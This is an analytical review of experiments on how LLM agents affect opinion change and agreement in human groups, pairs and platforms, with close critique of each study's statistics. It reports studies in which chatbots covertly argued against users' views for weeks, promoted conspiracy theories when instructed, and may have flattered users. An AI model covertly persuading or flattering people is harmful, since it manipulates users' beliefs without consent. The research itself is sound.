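Conversations between people and agents led to 47 changes of opinion, 43 of them by agents. A score for the whole group would have shown movement towards agreement, but not that the people had hardly changed their opinions. The exact rates are weak evidence about current models because these agents ran on GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, and because Flamino and colleagues assigned each agent a level of stubbornness.

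More recent models also tend to follow the people around them. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026), 12 models played the parts of 341 people from an earlier experiment. Each model rated a political statement, saw the ratings from others that the real person had seen, and could then revise its answer. The researchers correlated each participant's change of opinion with the distance between their first answer and the average of the answers they saw. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight. If Grok behaves like most of these models, its statements will tend to lower the polarisation of any network that includes them.

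One-to-one conversations can produce the same imbalance. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), talking to a chatbot did not shift people's opinions significantly more than reading fixed statements did, but the chatbot moved clearly towards the person's side. But Chen and colleagues found that people moved further than agents in groups where at least a third of the members were LLMs.

### What the grid adds, and a missing comparison

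The grid has a clear advantage over many experiments with AI helpers because Grok takes over positions that people would otherwise hold, so the hybrid network has exactly as many links as the all-human one. The hybrid result therefore cannot come from an extra channel between the two camps, which is enough to bring people together in the simple models of influence.

Gaubert and colleagues cite *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* in support of the idea that agents can bridge opposing views. That experiment added simple bots to groups of people doing a creative task. It did not test language models or measure agreement on a contested question. The bots also brought extra links, and according to the paper, better connections may explain some of the benefit.

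The procedure of selecting and rewriting statements comes partly from *Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms in Experimental Social Networks* (2025), in which people chose melodies from their neighbours and sang them back. The differences between network shapes were much smaller in conditions that used chance to replace people's selections or to remove the biases in how they reproduced the melodies. Gaubert and colleagues have no such condition, although one would help separate the effect of people's choices from that of copying.

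Copying alone reduces variety, because any statement that nobody selects is lost. Suppose all 25 positions copied a statement at random from anywhere in the grid, without rewriting it. The polarisation index would fall by 1/25 per round on average, and after eight rounds it would be

0.99 × (24/25)⁸ ≈ 0.71

On the real grid, the fall would be slower at first because most positions begin with neighbours on their own side, so random copying is unlikely to produce the whole drop to 0.45 or 0.20. The choices made by people and Grok, and the neutral statements they wrote, probably contributed. A run with random selection would give a proper baseline without needing any people.

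Gaubert and colleagues have published their data, prompts and starting statements, which makes the experiment easy to repeat in principle, but each new all-human run requires recruiting another 200 people. As of early December 2026, no further runs or replications of the human and hybrid networks appear to have been published.

### Other hybrid networks

An earlier experiment with the same kind of grid had the opposite result. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, asked people and GPT-4o to choose and develop a story about a man who has lost his key. Over 25 rounds, the stories became less varied in the AI-only network and more varied in the hybrid network, which ended with the most diverse stories of any network.

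The instructions probably explain much of the contrast. Shiiku and colleagues asked participants to add their own details and ideas, while Gaubert and colleagues asked them to find what a group would accept. Mixing people with agents does not seem to make a network more uniform on every task. The earlier experiment's participant numbers also match one network per condition, so it has the same weakness as the later one. In its hybrid network, people took 254 of the reported turns and GPT-4o took 371, so the human share was 41%, not half.

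A later writing experiment suggests that such results generalise poorly. Shiiku and colleagues found more diversity in the AI-only network than in the human-only one, because GPT-4o dropped most of the original story while people kept the man and his key. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reports the reverse on both points. In its chains of writers, human stories were more diverse, and people were more likely to remove or transform what they received, while AI agents tended to keep it and elaborate. The two experiments organised the writing differently, which may explain the conflict.

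Chen and colleagues' description game also had a condition in which half of the members were agents. The final descriptions in that condition were 14.5% less similar than in the all-human group. The red meat network had the opposite result with the same mix of people and agents, though each of these results may come from only one run.

In another design, each person joins a simulated social network of LLM agents. *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* reports a study of 122 people who used such a network. The simulation reproduced important features of polarised online debate. This design lets researchers closely control what each person sees, but it cannot show whether people come to agree with one another.

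Agents may also change how quickly something spreads. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025) repeated a choice experiment with LLM agents in place of people, then used the results in a simulation. The agents generally needed to see fewer others adopt something than people did before they adopted it too, so it spread faster and further in the simulation. Faster spread can help a network agree if one option is ahead, but if two opposing views are spreading, it may only make two camps form sooner.

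The largest of these experiments with people recorded individual beliefs and did not count the agents in the score. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) recruited 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. In live sessions of 10 to 28 people, participants rated how far they believed a political statement on a five-point scale. They then saw either three other people's answers, or two people's answers and a message from an LLM, and could change their rating. The LLM had been told whether the statement was true and adapted its argument to each person's likely preferences in news and style.

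People who saw the LLM's message moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, and those who didn't moved 0.10. (One table in the paper swaps the two groups' labels.) The published confidence intervals appear to treat everyone as independent, although people in the same session influenced each other. Even if sessions had 20 people and a fifth of the variation lay between sessions, the difference would still be about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

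The agent also affected whom people listened to. Of the people with an agent in their network, 70% chose to follow it at least once. Compared with the control group, they tended to follow people with more accurate beliefs. This can strengthen the agent's influence, because people then hear its view from others too.

Proma and colleagues did not test whether people's opinions moved closer together. Their agent pulls everyone towards one answer, like the fixed agent in the mathematical models, so any convergence it caused would also be steering. The researchers supplied a true answer in this study, but they warn that a similar agent could spread false beliefs.

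## Groups of people and models that must settle on a description

Chen and colleagues designed a game in which 24 players look for a shared way to describe an ambiguous shape. Any description will do if everyone uses it. Social scientists call such an arbitrary but shared solution a convention. Unlike the agent in Proma and colleagues' study, the LLM agents here have no true answer to promote. They take part as ordinary players, and the researchers varied how many of the 24 were LLM agents.

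### The game and its scores

The shape is a tangram, a figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software pairs the players at random. Both partners write one English sentence about the shape, then see each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences are. The score determines their pay for the round, from a loss of 1 yuan to a gain of 2. The human players, recruited at Chinese universities, knew that some partners might be AI agents but not how many. The agents were copies of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an older open model from Alibaba that can read images.

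Let eᵢ be the list of numbers that a sentence encoder produces for player i's sentence. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 for identical sentences and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The consensus score is the average over all 276 pairs of players in the last round:

C = (1/276) Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

To find out who moved towards whom, Chen and colleagues averaged the first-round sentences of the people and of the agents separately. They then calculated each player's distance (1 minus the cosine) from the other side's first-round average. A player's movement is how much that distance fell between the first round and the last.

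| Share of agents | People | Agents | Consensus score | Change from all-human group | Chance that a random person moved further than a random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% | 29% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% | 81% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% | 90% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% | 95% |

The last column and some of the scores are calculated from the published percentages and test statistics.

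Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people agree, a larger minority or an even split disrupts agreement, and a large majority restores it around the agents' descriptions. When agents made up 12.5% of participants, they appeared to move further than the people did, but there were only three agents and the difference was not statistically significant. They may simply have followed the majority, as the agents in De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's simulations tended to do. At the three higher proportions, people moved significantly further than agents.

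### Rabbits and triangles

The 12.5% group's rabbit and the 75% group's triangles and squares also differ in style. An LLM judge rated how far the descriptions from the last five rounds compared the shape to something real. The 12.5% group averaged 0.80 out of 1, and the 75% group averaged 0.05. The 75% group's descriptions were also less likely to treat the shape as a whole (0.35 against 0.69) and never showed it doing anything. Two other LLM judges gave ratings with the same pattern. Chen and colleagues also call the agent-led descriptions less dense in ideas, though the difference was only 2%.

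The researchers traced each surviving word to the players who used it in the first three rounds after it appeared. When agents made up a third of the group, each agent used a typical surviving word about 1.5 times as often as each person did, so agents accounted for roughly 44% of its early uses. The researchers write that agents contributed 60.7% of the final words, which overstates the agents' role because the measure already adjusts for group size, so that 50% means equal contributions per head. On the same scale, the agents' contribution to the surviving ideas was only about 36%. When agents made up 75% of the group, it was 100%, so no person used any of those ideas in the first three rounds after it appeared.

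If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the 12.5% group would have reported more agreement with their group's final description than the person from the 75% group about 87% of the time, counting ties as half. However, only six people took part in the 75% group.

### How agents might come to lead

Chen and colleagues' explanation starts with what they call a shared linguistic prior. Copies of one model have had the same training, so their first descriptions are more alike than people's. A simple model in Baronchelli's *The emergence of consensus* (2018) shows why this similarity helps the agents. If players copy one another at random until only one description is left, each description's chance of winning equals the share of players who started with it. If eight agents start with the same sentence and 16 people each start with a different one, the agents' sentence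 wins a third of the time and each person's wins about 4% of the time.

In this model, agents can lead without being persuasive or stubborn. This is consistent with another result from Chen and colleagues, who estimated how much each player influenced others and found no significant difference between agents and people.

The explanation also relies on agents changing less than people, which keeps the group's point of attraction in place. People did adjust their descriptions more over the 40 rounds, but the measure of how far players adopt a partner's wording is hard to interpret. As printed, the formula tests whether a player's new sentence is closer than their last one to their current partner's sentence. Because the player has not yet seen that sentence, the formula captures movement towards the group in general, not imitation of a partner. Agents that start close together also have less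 distance to cover, so they could look steady even if they adjusted as readily as people.

Finally, people are said to resist the agents at first and then conform. After the game, each person looked back at nine rounds, guessed whether the partner was a person or an AI, and rated how willing they were to adopt the partner's sentence. Willingness was 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was an AI. People were also more willing to adopt a sentence that was close to their own or to the group's average. In the 75% group, people were more willing to adopt the sentence when they thought the partner was an AI.

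The p-values overstate the evidence from these ratings because the analysis treats 495 ratings from 55 people as independent. People may also have guessed "AI" because they disliked a sentence, rather than disliked it because they thought an AI wrote it. Pay could explain the apparent conformity. With 18 agents among the 24 players, a person meets an agent in 78% of rounds and earns most by writing what agents write. With 3 agents, a person meets one in only 13% of rounds. Conformity may still contribute, since *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (2026) reports that a united AI majority produced the fastest changes of opinion on informative tasks.

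### Changing the agents

Chen and colleagues ran three more groups, each made up of 33.3% agents, to test the mechanism. They told the agents in one group to imitate their partners and those in another to keep their own wording. In the third, they used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller and weaker model.

| Agents | Consensus score | Agents' contribution to ideas divided by contribution to words |
|---|---|---|
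| Standard | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate partners | about 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their own wording | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Weaker model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

Agents that imitated their partners had less influence on the ideas relative to their influence on the words, but the group agreed no better. When agents kept their own wording, their relative influence on the ideas was greater and the consensus score fell. The score includes the agents' own sentences, which barely changed, so the fall does not show that people agreed less with each other.

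The weaker model had the largest effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that it could not keep its descriptions consistent, so it had little influence on people, who converged among themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, because only 120 of the 276 pairs consisted of two people. If those pairs were as similar as in the all-human group, the other 156 must have averaged about 0.75 to produce the overall score of 0.725. The weaker agents must therefore have ended up writing descriptions much like people's.

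Experiments without people also suggest that weaker models have less influence. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed three models from the same family and gave each model a different meaningless starting label. In all seven families, including Qwen 2.5, groups most often settled on the strongest model's label. The researchers suggest that stronger models amplify whatever is most common in their memory, which keeps them consistent. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), groups made up only of Qwen2.5-7B agreed in just two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as groups of other models.

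If the result holds up, a more capable model could be a worse group member when the aim is to help people agree with each other. So far, the evidence comes from one group of 16 people and eight agents.

### One group per condition

The supplement confirms that Chen and colleagues ran each condition once, because it lists 127 people in eight conditions, and the people and agents in each add up to 24. The p-values therefore give little information about how much the score would change in another run.

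Chen and colleagues also adjusted each member's score for that person's usual similarity to others. The adjustments cancel out in the group average but reduce the spread between members. If the significance tests used the adjusted scores, the reduced spread would have made the p-values even smaller.

A difference between two single groups is significant at the 5% level only if groups with the same mix vary little. The standard deviation between such groups is unknown, but it would have to be about 0.02 or less for the rise at 12.5% to be significant, and 0.06 or less for the fall at 33.3%.

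Chance also affects what a group settles on. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 identical agents chose a name from a list, with 20 to 40 runs for each model. Groups of the same model settled on different names, and they settled on some names more often than others even when single agents had no initial preference. Group size also matters. Shamim Quadir, in a news release from City St George's, University of London, describes research in which groups of the same model reached opposite outcomes only because one group was larger.

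The eight groups together provide some evidence of disruption. The four with the standard model at 33.3% or 50%, including those with changed instructions, scored between 0.48 and 0.59. The other four scored between 0.695 and 0.751. If the conditions made no difference, the chance that those particular four would score lowest is 1 in 70. The evidence is weaker than that, because the groups were divided this way after the scores were known.

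The rise at 12.5% has no such support. It is the result most relevant to the claim that agents help people agree, and it comes from one group that scored 0.056 higher than another.

### Whose agreement the score measures

As in the red meat network, the result includes the agents' own statements. The mix of pairs changes greatly with the share of agents.

| Share of agents | Two people | Two agents | One of each |
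|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 276 | 0 | 0 |
| 12.5% | 210 | 3 | 63 |
| 33.3% | 120 | 28 | 128 |
| 50% | 66 | 66 | 144 |
| 75% | 15 | 153 | 108 |

When agents make up 75% of the group, more than half of the pairs consist of two agents, and only 5% consist of two people. The choice of tangram also gave the agents a head start. Chen and colleagues had the same Qwen model describe each candidate shape ten times, and kept shapes whose descriptions had an average similarity between 0.65 and 0.70. The all-human group scored 0.695 after 40 rounds. Agents could therefore start with descriptions about as similar as the ones people ended with, which makes the recovery at 75% less impressive.

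The mix of pairs could also produce a dip in the middle. If pairs of the same kind always scored 0.75 and mixed pairs always scored 0.40, the five groups would score 0.75, 0.67, 0.59, 0.57 and 0.61, even though people agreed with one another equally well in all of them. The mix of pairs cannot explain the rise at 12.5% or the full recovery at 75%, but it could account for much of the apparent disruption.

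With 12.5% agents, the people must have agreed more closely than those in the all-human group. Otherwise the score could not have exceeded 0.73, even if all three agents had written the sentence that best matched everyone else's. The agents may have caused this, or the people in this group may have happened to see the shape in similar ways. Reporting the similarity between people separately would show how large the difference was.

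Chen and colleagues also write that a low share of agents accelerates agreement. Their comparison uses only the final round, so it does not measure speed. They could measure it with the sentences they have from all 40 rounds.

### One person and one model

Experiments with pairs are simpler and have many more independent runs. In Jones, Lombardi and colleagues' *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), partners took turns describing one of ten tangrams so that the other could pick it out. By the last of five blocks, pairs of people chose correctly 93% of the time, pairs of GPT-5 agents 99%, and mixed pairs 70%. Human pairs compared the shape to something real in 68% of descriptions, while GPT-5 pairs did so in 5%. The geometric style that Chen and colleagues found therefore occurs beyond Qwen and beyond a single group.

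When the researchers told GPT-5 to write short descriptions based on comparisons, mixed pairs improved slightly but still did worse than human pairs. The researchers suggest that partners need to see the shapes similarly, not just describe them in a similar style. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that people and agents can each agree among themselves and still struggle to agree with each other.

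However, shared training is not always enough for agents to agree. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 89 pairs matched pictures of baskets over four rounds. Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points per round for human pairs and fell by about 5 for GPT-5.2 pairs. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy fell by 15 points per round.

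Agents also do not always lead when they make up half of a group. In Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues' *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), 15 people each developed a made-up language with Llama 3 70B, and 15 pairs of people developed one with each other. The mixed pairs' languages ended up more like those of human pairs than LLM pairs. The single agent in each mixed pair had no copies of itself to reinforce its choices, and both partners had begun by learning the same words. The contrast with Chen and colleagues' 50% group is therefore compatible with the shared-prior explanation.

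### A label and a contested question

Baronchelli explains that conventions last because anyone who departs from one alone ends up worse off. In the tangram game, someone who sees a rabbit but writes "triangle" to match the group gives up little and earns more. Someone who opposes higher taxes gives up much more by endorsing them, and usually earns nothing for matching the group.

Groups find it harder to agree when their members prefer different outcomes, even if only because they are paid to. Baronchelli reviews an earlier, human version of Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann's red-or-blue game, in which 36 people with evenly split preferences reached consensus in 57% of trials. Political questions also involve evidence, values and loyalty to others, and people can keep disagreeing about them.

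Whatever the agents have in common would also matter more. In the tangram game, they share a habit of describing shapes by their parts, but on a political question they could share an opinion, and the same process would then steer the group towards it. Chen and colleagues recommend a low share of agents for deliberation platforms, where people discuss public issues. Their experiment cannot support that advice, because its players had no opposing views to reconcile.

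## Experiments on single people talking with models

People who talk with a chatbot about immigration or a war often have opposing views to give up, unlike the players in the tangram game. Many experiments consist of one person having one such conversation. Each person is a separate observation, so these studies avoid the problem of having one run per condition. They measure how much a person's opinion changes after hearing from an LLM, which is the quantity needed to set the weight on the agent's opinion in an averaging model. The studies don't measure what that person later says to friends or how the friends respond.

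People give more weight to some models than to others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven LLMs in two experiments with 19,145 people. The LLMs were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Grok was also the agent in the red meat network, though perhaps in a different version, so unusual persuasiveness is unlikely to explain that network's low polarisation.

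### Moving people to the middle

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) is the most direct attempt to depolarise people one at a time. In the first of its two preregistered experiments, 811 Americans rated US support for Ukraine from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded people who chose 4, "keep the current level of support". The others talked for six minutes with GPT-4o, which was given their answer. In half the conditions, Walter instructed it to persuade them to choose 4, using fact-checked arguments suited to their side. In the control condition, he instructed it to make people feel validated and more confident in their existing view.

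The depolarising chatbot reduced people's distance from 4 by 0.39 points more than the control chatbot did (95% interval 0.26 to 0.52). Walter describes this as 20 percentage points, but that figure makes sense only as a fall of about 20% from a starting distance of roughly 2 points. Most people in both conditions gave the same answer before and after, so the average reflects larger moves by a minority. In the depolarising condition, the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58 points. It did not change in the control condition.

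About a month later, Walter contacted the participants again from a different account, with a survey designed to look unrelated. Roughly 70% took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. The disguise matters because people who recognise a study may repeat the answer they think the researcher wants.

The control chatbot was not really neutral, since it tried to keep people's views where they were. Part of the 0.39 points could therefore come from its effect on the control group, though that part is probably small. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations meant to strengthen people's views did not raise their confidence, while conversations meant to weaken those views lowered it for up to 21 days.

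### Does it take a chatbot?

Walter's second experiment compared GPT-4o with human persuaders and a written list of arguments. As before, participants gave their views on a seven-point scale, this time on whether the US should admit fewer immigrants, and the experiment excluded anyone who started at 4. One group talked with GPT-4o. Another talked with a person from the opposite side, who had secret instructions to move them towards 4 and could earn $1 for succeeding. A third group read the list of arguments given to GPT-4o and the human persuaders.

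Walter reports that the text, the chatbot and the human persuaders each reduced polarisation by about 10 percentage points, with no significant differences between them. Tested separately, the reduction was significant for the text (p < 0.001) and the chatbot (p = 0.016) but not for the human persuaders (p = 0.143). People enjoyed the chatbot most. Learning something new and trusting the source predicted who changed their mind, but enjoyment did not.

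Even the 10-point figure may be too high, because the experiment had no group without a depolarising message. Some people who usually answer 4, the midpoint, will have chosen 3 or 5 the first time by chance, and they will tend to move back. Walter had excluded people who first answered 4, so none could move outwards from there to offset this. Average distance from the midpoint would therefore fall somewhat if everyone answered twice with no message in between. The human persuaders' own distance fell from 1.87 to 1.75, although their partners had no instructions to moderate them. Chance may explain part of that fall, but the persuaders had also read the arguments and talked to an opponent.

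Studies differ on whether conversation is much more persuasive than a written message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a static message, and GPT-4.5 52% more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring the message to the person was much more persuasive than one generic text.

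In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), newer LLMs were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters across 18,978 conversations. Their advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an LLM limited to human writing speed and message length. An agent in a group chat needs similar limits to give others a chance to speak, so its advantage there may be much smaller.

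### Persuasion and mediation

Walter's depolarising chatbot persuades people rather than mediating between them, because a mediator's proposal depends on what the members of the group think. The chatbot adapts its arguments to each person, but it always tries to move that person's opinion to 4. It resembles the agent with a fixed opinion in the averaging models, and the researcher chooses that opinion.

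The two tasks can even conflict. Suppose four friends all answer 6, so a mediator has nothing to do. If the chatbot persuades two of them to choose 4, their average distance from the middle falls from 2 points to 1, which counts as depolarisation on Walter's main measure. But the friends now disagree, and the variance of their opinions has risen from 0 to 1.

The midpoint also has political content. On Ukraine, choosing 4 meant supporting the policy at the time, so a chatbot that moves people there builds support for the status quo. Walter acknowledges that people who favour depolarisation in general stop agreeing once somebody names the position to move towards, but defends the midpoint as a natural reference point and the most popular answer before the exclusions. That is a reasonable basis for an experiment but would be a weak one for a public service, because the people being moved did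 not choose the position they are moved towards.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method in both directions. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM, which substantially raised or lowered their belief depending on its instructions. Telling the LLM to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies. Accuracy can guide persuasion on factual questions, but it can't settle value questions such as how many immigrants a country should admit.

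### Conversations without a target

Most chatbots are not instructed to change their users' opinions. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested conversations closer to this ordinary use. They recruited 4,088 Americans and asked them to discuss one of 12 topics, covering 65 policy proposals, with one of six LLMs, except for a control group of a quarter of the participants, who talked about travel instead.

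Hewitt and colleagues compared the results with four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the same survey again. The researchers consider this a legitimate way for people to change their minds, so they use it as a standard for judging the influence of LLMs.

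On average, opinions about the proposals tended to move in the same direction after the LLM conversations as they had in the polls. The association was significant for both the general political questions (p = 0.02) and those about chatbot policy (p = 0.01), and absent in the control group. The six LLMs had similar effects. However, participants' opinions also moved closer together in the polls, but not after the LLM conversations.

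| Change on a scale from 0 to 10 | Deliberative polls | LLM conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of opinions | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The standard deviation of opinions rose significantly after the LLM conversations, but the rise did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). The conversations probably did not depolarise people, but this result is too weak to conclude that they polarised them.

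An average can shift without the spread shrinking, and a short formula gives the exact condition. If x is a person's opinion before the conversation and d is the change, then

Var(x + d) = Var(x) + Var(d) + 2 Cov(x, d)

The changes add variance because people respond differently. The spread falls only if the covariance between starting opinions and changes is negative enough to outweigh this, so people with high scores must tend to move down and people with low scores up. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 3. Everyone moves 5% of the way to the average, plus an individual shift that is unrelated to their starting view and has a standard deviation of 1. The variance rises from 9 to 0.95² × 9 + 1, or about 9.12. The group is slightly more spread out, even though people moved towards the middle on average.

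Walter's chatbot was instructed to argue in opposite directions with the two sides, which built in this negative covariance. The LLMs in DeliberationBench had no such instructions. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that these LLMs may also have told users what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

Comparing the polls with the chatbot conversations can't establish that people depolarise when they talk with each other but not when they talk with an LLM. People weren't randomly assigned to attend a poll or use a chatbot, the polls were held years earlier, and poll participants had briefing material and experts as well as each other.

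How much an LLM influences people also depends on its instructions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLMs moved people's views when told to argue for a side but had no detectable effect when they only gave information. These findings are compatible with those of Hewitt and colleagues, who looked at each proposal separately, because the 2025 study looked for movement towards the model's own political position.

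### Open and covert persuasion

In nearly all these experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a political subject with a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much of the persuasive effect remains when people use a chatbot as they please. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. Over eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

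Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk of AI, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that strong results in studies have not carried over to the real world.

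The same limit applies to hopes that chatbots will depolarise people. An agent that could close a large gap in opinion in one dedicated conversation may do almost nothing if its users mostly ask about other things, such as recipes. In a network, by contrast, an agent's messages appear among those of other members even if nobody asked for them. People can still scroll past them, so neither figure can be used in a network model without adjustment.

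Arguing against everyone's existing view is also a poor way to produce agreement on a yes-or-no question. Suppose 80 people in 100 favour a policy, and open conversations move 21% of each side to the other answer. Support falls to about 67, and group agreement falls from 60 to 35. An evenly split group would stay evenly split, though some members would switch sides. On a continuous scale, the same approach could increase agreement. Two camps that each start one standard deviation from the average, and each move 0.36 standard deviations towards the other, end up 36% closer.

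### One person in a simulated group

People may respond differently to a group than to a single speaker. Researchers can study this by placing one person in a group of LLM agents and setting the majority opinion.

*People shift their political opinions to match the room* (Dolan, 2026, *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*) describes two experiments in which participants joined small group chats with LLM agents that played their co-workers. The researchers randomly set the agents to lean conservative or liberal. People in the conservative chats expressed more conservative positions than people in the liberal chats, after the researchers accounted for each person's own politics.

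Because participants were assigned to rooms at random, this is good evidence that people conform in what they say, but it doesn't show that their beliefs changed. Someone who softens an opinion at work to keep the peace may still hold the same view that evening. To test whether beliefs changed, researchers would need to ask people privately before the chat and again some time after it.

In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, researchers asked participants privately for their views. Each person spent ten minutes alone on an imitation of X, reading posts by 30 LLM agents about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The agents were either extreme and confrontational or moderate and cooperative, and 30%, 50% or 70% of the posts in the feed were in favour.

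On a five-point scale, people rated the confrontational debate as much more polarised (4.46 against 3.35) and more emotional (3.58 against 2.44). Their own opinions did not change significantly with either the tone or the balance of the feed. The largest average shift was 0.41 points against basic income, among people who saw a confrontational debate with mostly opposing posts. With about 20 people per condition, a comparison of two conditions had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.44 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

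The two designs put people under different kinds of pressure. The agents on the imitation platform had written all their posts beforehand, so nobody answered a participant who disagreed. In the simulated workplace, the participant took part in a conversation. Both results would make sense if people adjust what they say to an audience that can reply but change their private opinions much less. The studies also differed in their subjects, settings and measures, so they do not test this explanation.

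### From one person to a network

Individual effects add up to depolarisation only if people on both sides are willing to listen. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28%. Suppose an agent at 0 talks to people at −1 and +1. The first gives the agent's position a weight of 0.2, and the second, who has heard such a warning, gives it 28% less, or 0.144. They move to −0.80 and +0.86. They are now closer together, but their average has shifted slightly towards the side that distrusts the agent, even though the agent argued for the exact middle.

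The change also has to last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If a conversation closes a fifth of the distance to the middle, and people keep 40% of their total movement from one month to the next, then monthly conversations never close more than

0.2 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.29

or 29% of the original distance. Just before each new conversation, the figure is back to 12%. This assumes that people slip back towards their first opinion and that later conversations work as well as the first.

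How quickly people slip back toward their old opinions after talking to a chatbot will depend on their friends. Suppose there are two opposed camps of ten people each, and one member of each camp talks to a chatbot and moves 20% of the way to the middle. If each camp then averages its members' opinions, everyone ends up 2% closer to the middle than they started, and the person who talked to the chatbot loses nine-tenths of the change. If all 20 people talk to the chatbot and move that far, they all keep the full 20% change.

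Friends could also enlarge the effect. If the conversations bring two camps close enough to listen to each other, the camps can keep converging without the chatbot, as in the bounded-confidence example. An experiment on single people would record the same 20% whether the change later fades in their network or leads to consensus.

Finally, people's new opinions can influence the rest of the network only if they pass them on. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after their conversations. Arguments for and against a conspiracy theory had both changed what people believed, but the arguments against it had a large effect on the posts, while the arguments for it had little.

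Closer opinions may not make people treat their opponents better, either. Argyle and colleagues found that messages that moderated some people's attitudes had weaker and less consistent effects on how they treated political opponents. In Walter's second experiment, participants could share $1 with someone from the other side. They gave 20 to 25 cents on average, with no significant difference between those who had talked to the chatbot, talked to a person or read the text.

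## What has been observed on public platforms

Grok, the LLM in the red meat network, also takes part in public arguments between real people. X built it into the platform in March 2025, and users can tag it in a conversation to get a public reply in the thread. Researchers can collect hundreds of thousands of these exchanges, but they can't control who tags Grok, and they rarely know what anyone thought before or after reading its reply.

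### What people ask Grok to do

For *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) collected 41,735 English-language exchanges between August and November 2025 and used another LLM to sort them by the role Grok played. In 35% of exchanges, Grok answered questions. In 19%, a user asked it to support their side of an argument. It argued against a user in 12% and ruled on a disputed claim in 11%. None of the ten roles involves looking for a position that both sides could accept. Among users whose profiles centred on political conflict, 31% used Grok to support their side.

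Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, describe Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in political debates. They collected 182,707 threads and found that the most common topics included elections, wars and vaccine safety. Topics and sample conversations can show that people bring Grok into political arguments, but not how often they want a ruling rather than backing. Mei and colleagues found backing more common in their count. The two can also be hard to tell apart, because someone who asks "is this true?" under an opponent's post may already be sure that it isn't.

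Most of Grok's replies get few views. Half of those in Mei and colleagues' sample had 20 or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of about 39,000. Some replies had many more than 20 views, which raised the average to 147. At about 8,500 English-language replies an hour, that average implies roughly 1.25 million views an hour, so Grok could have little effect on most conversations and still reach many people.

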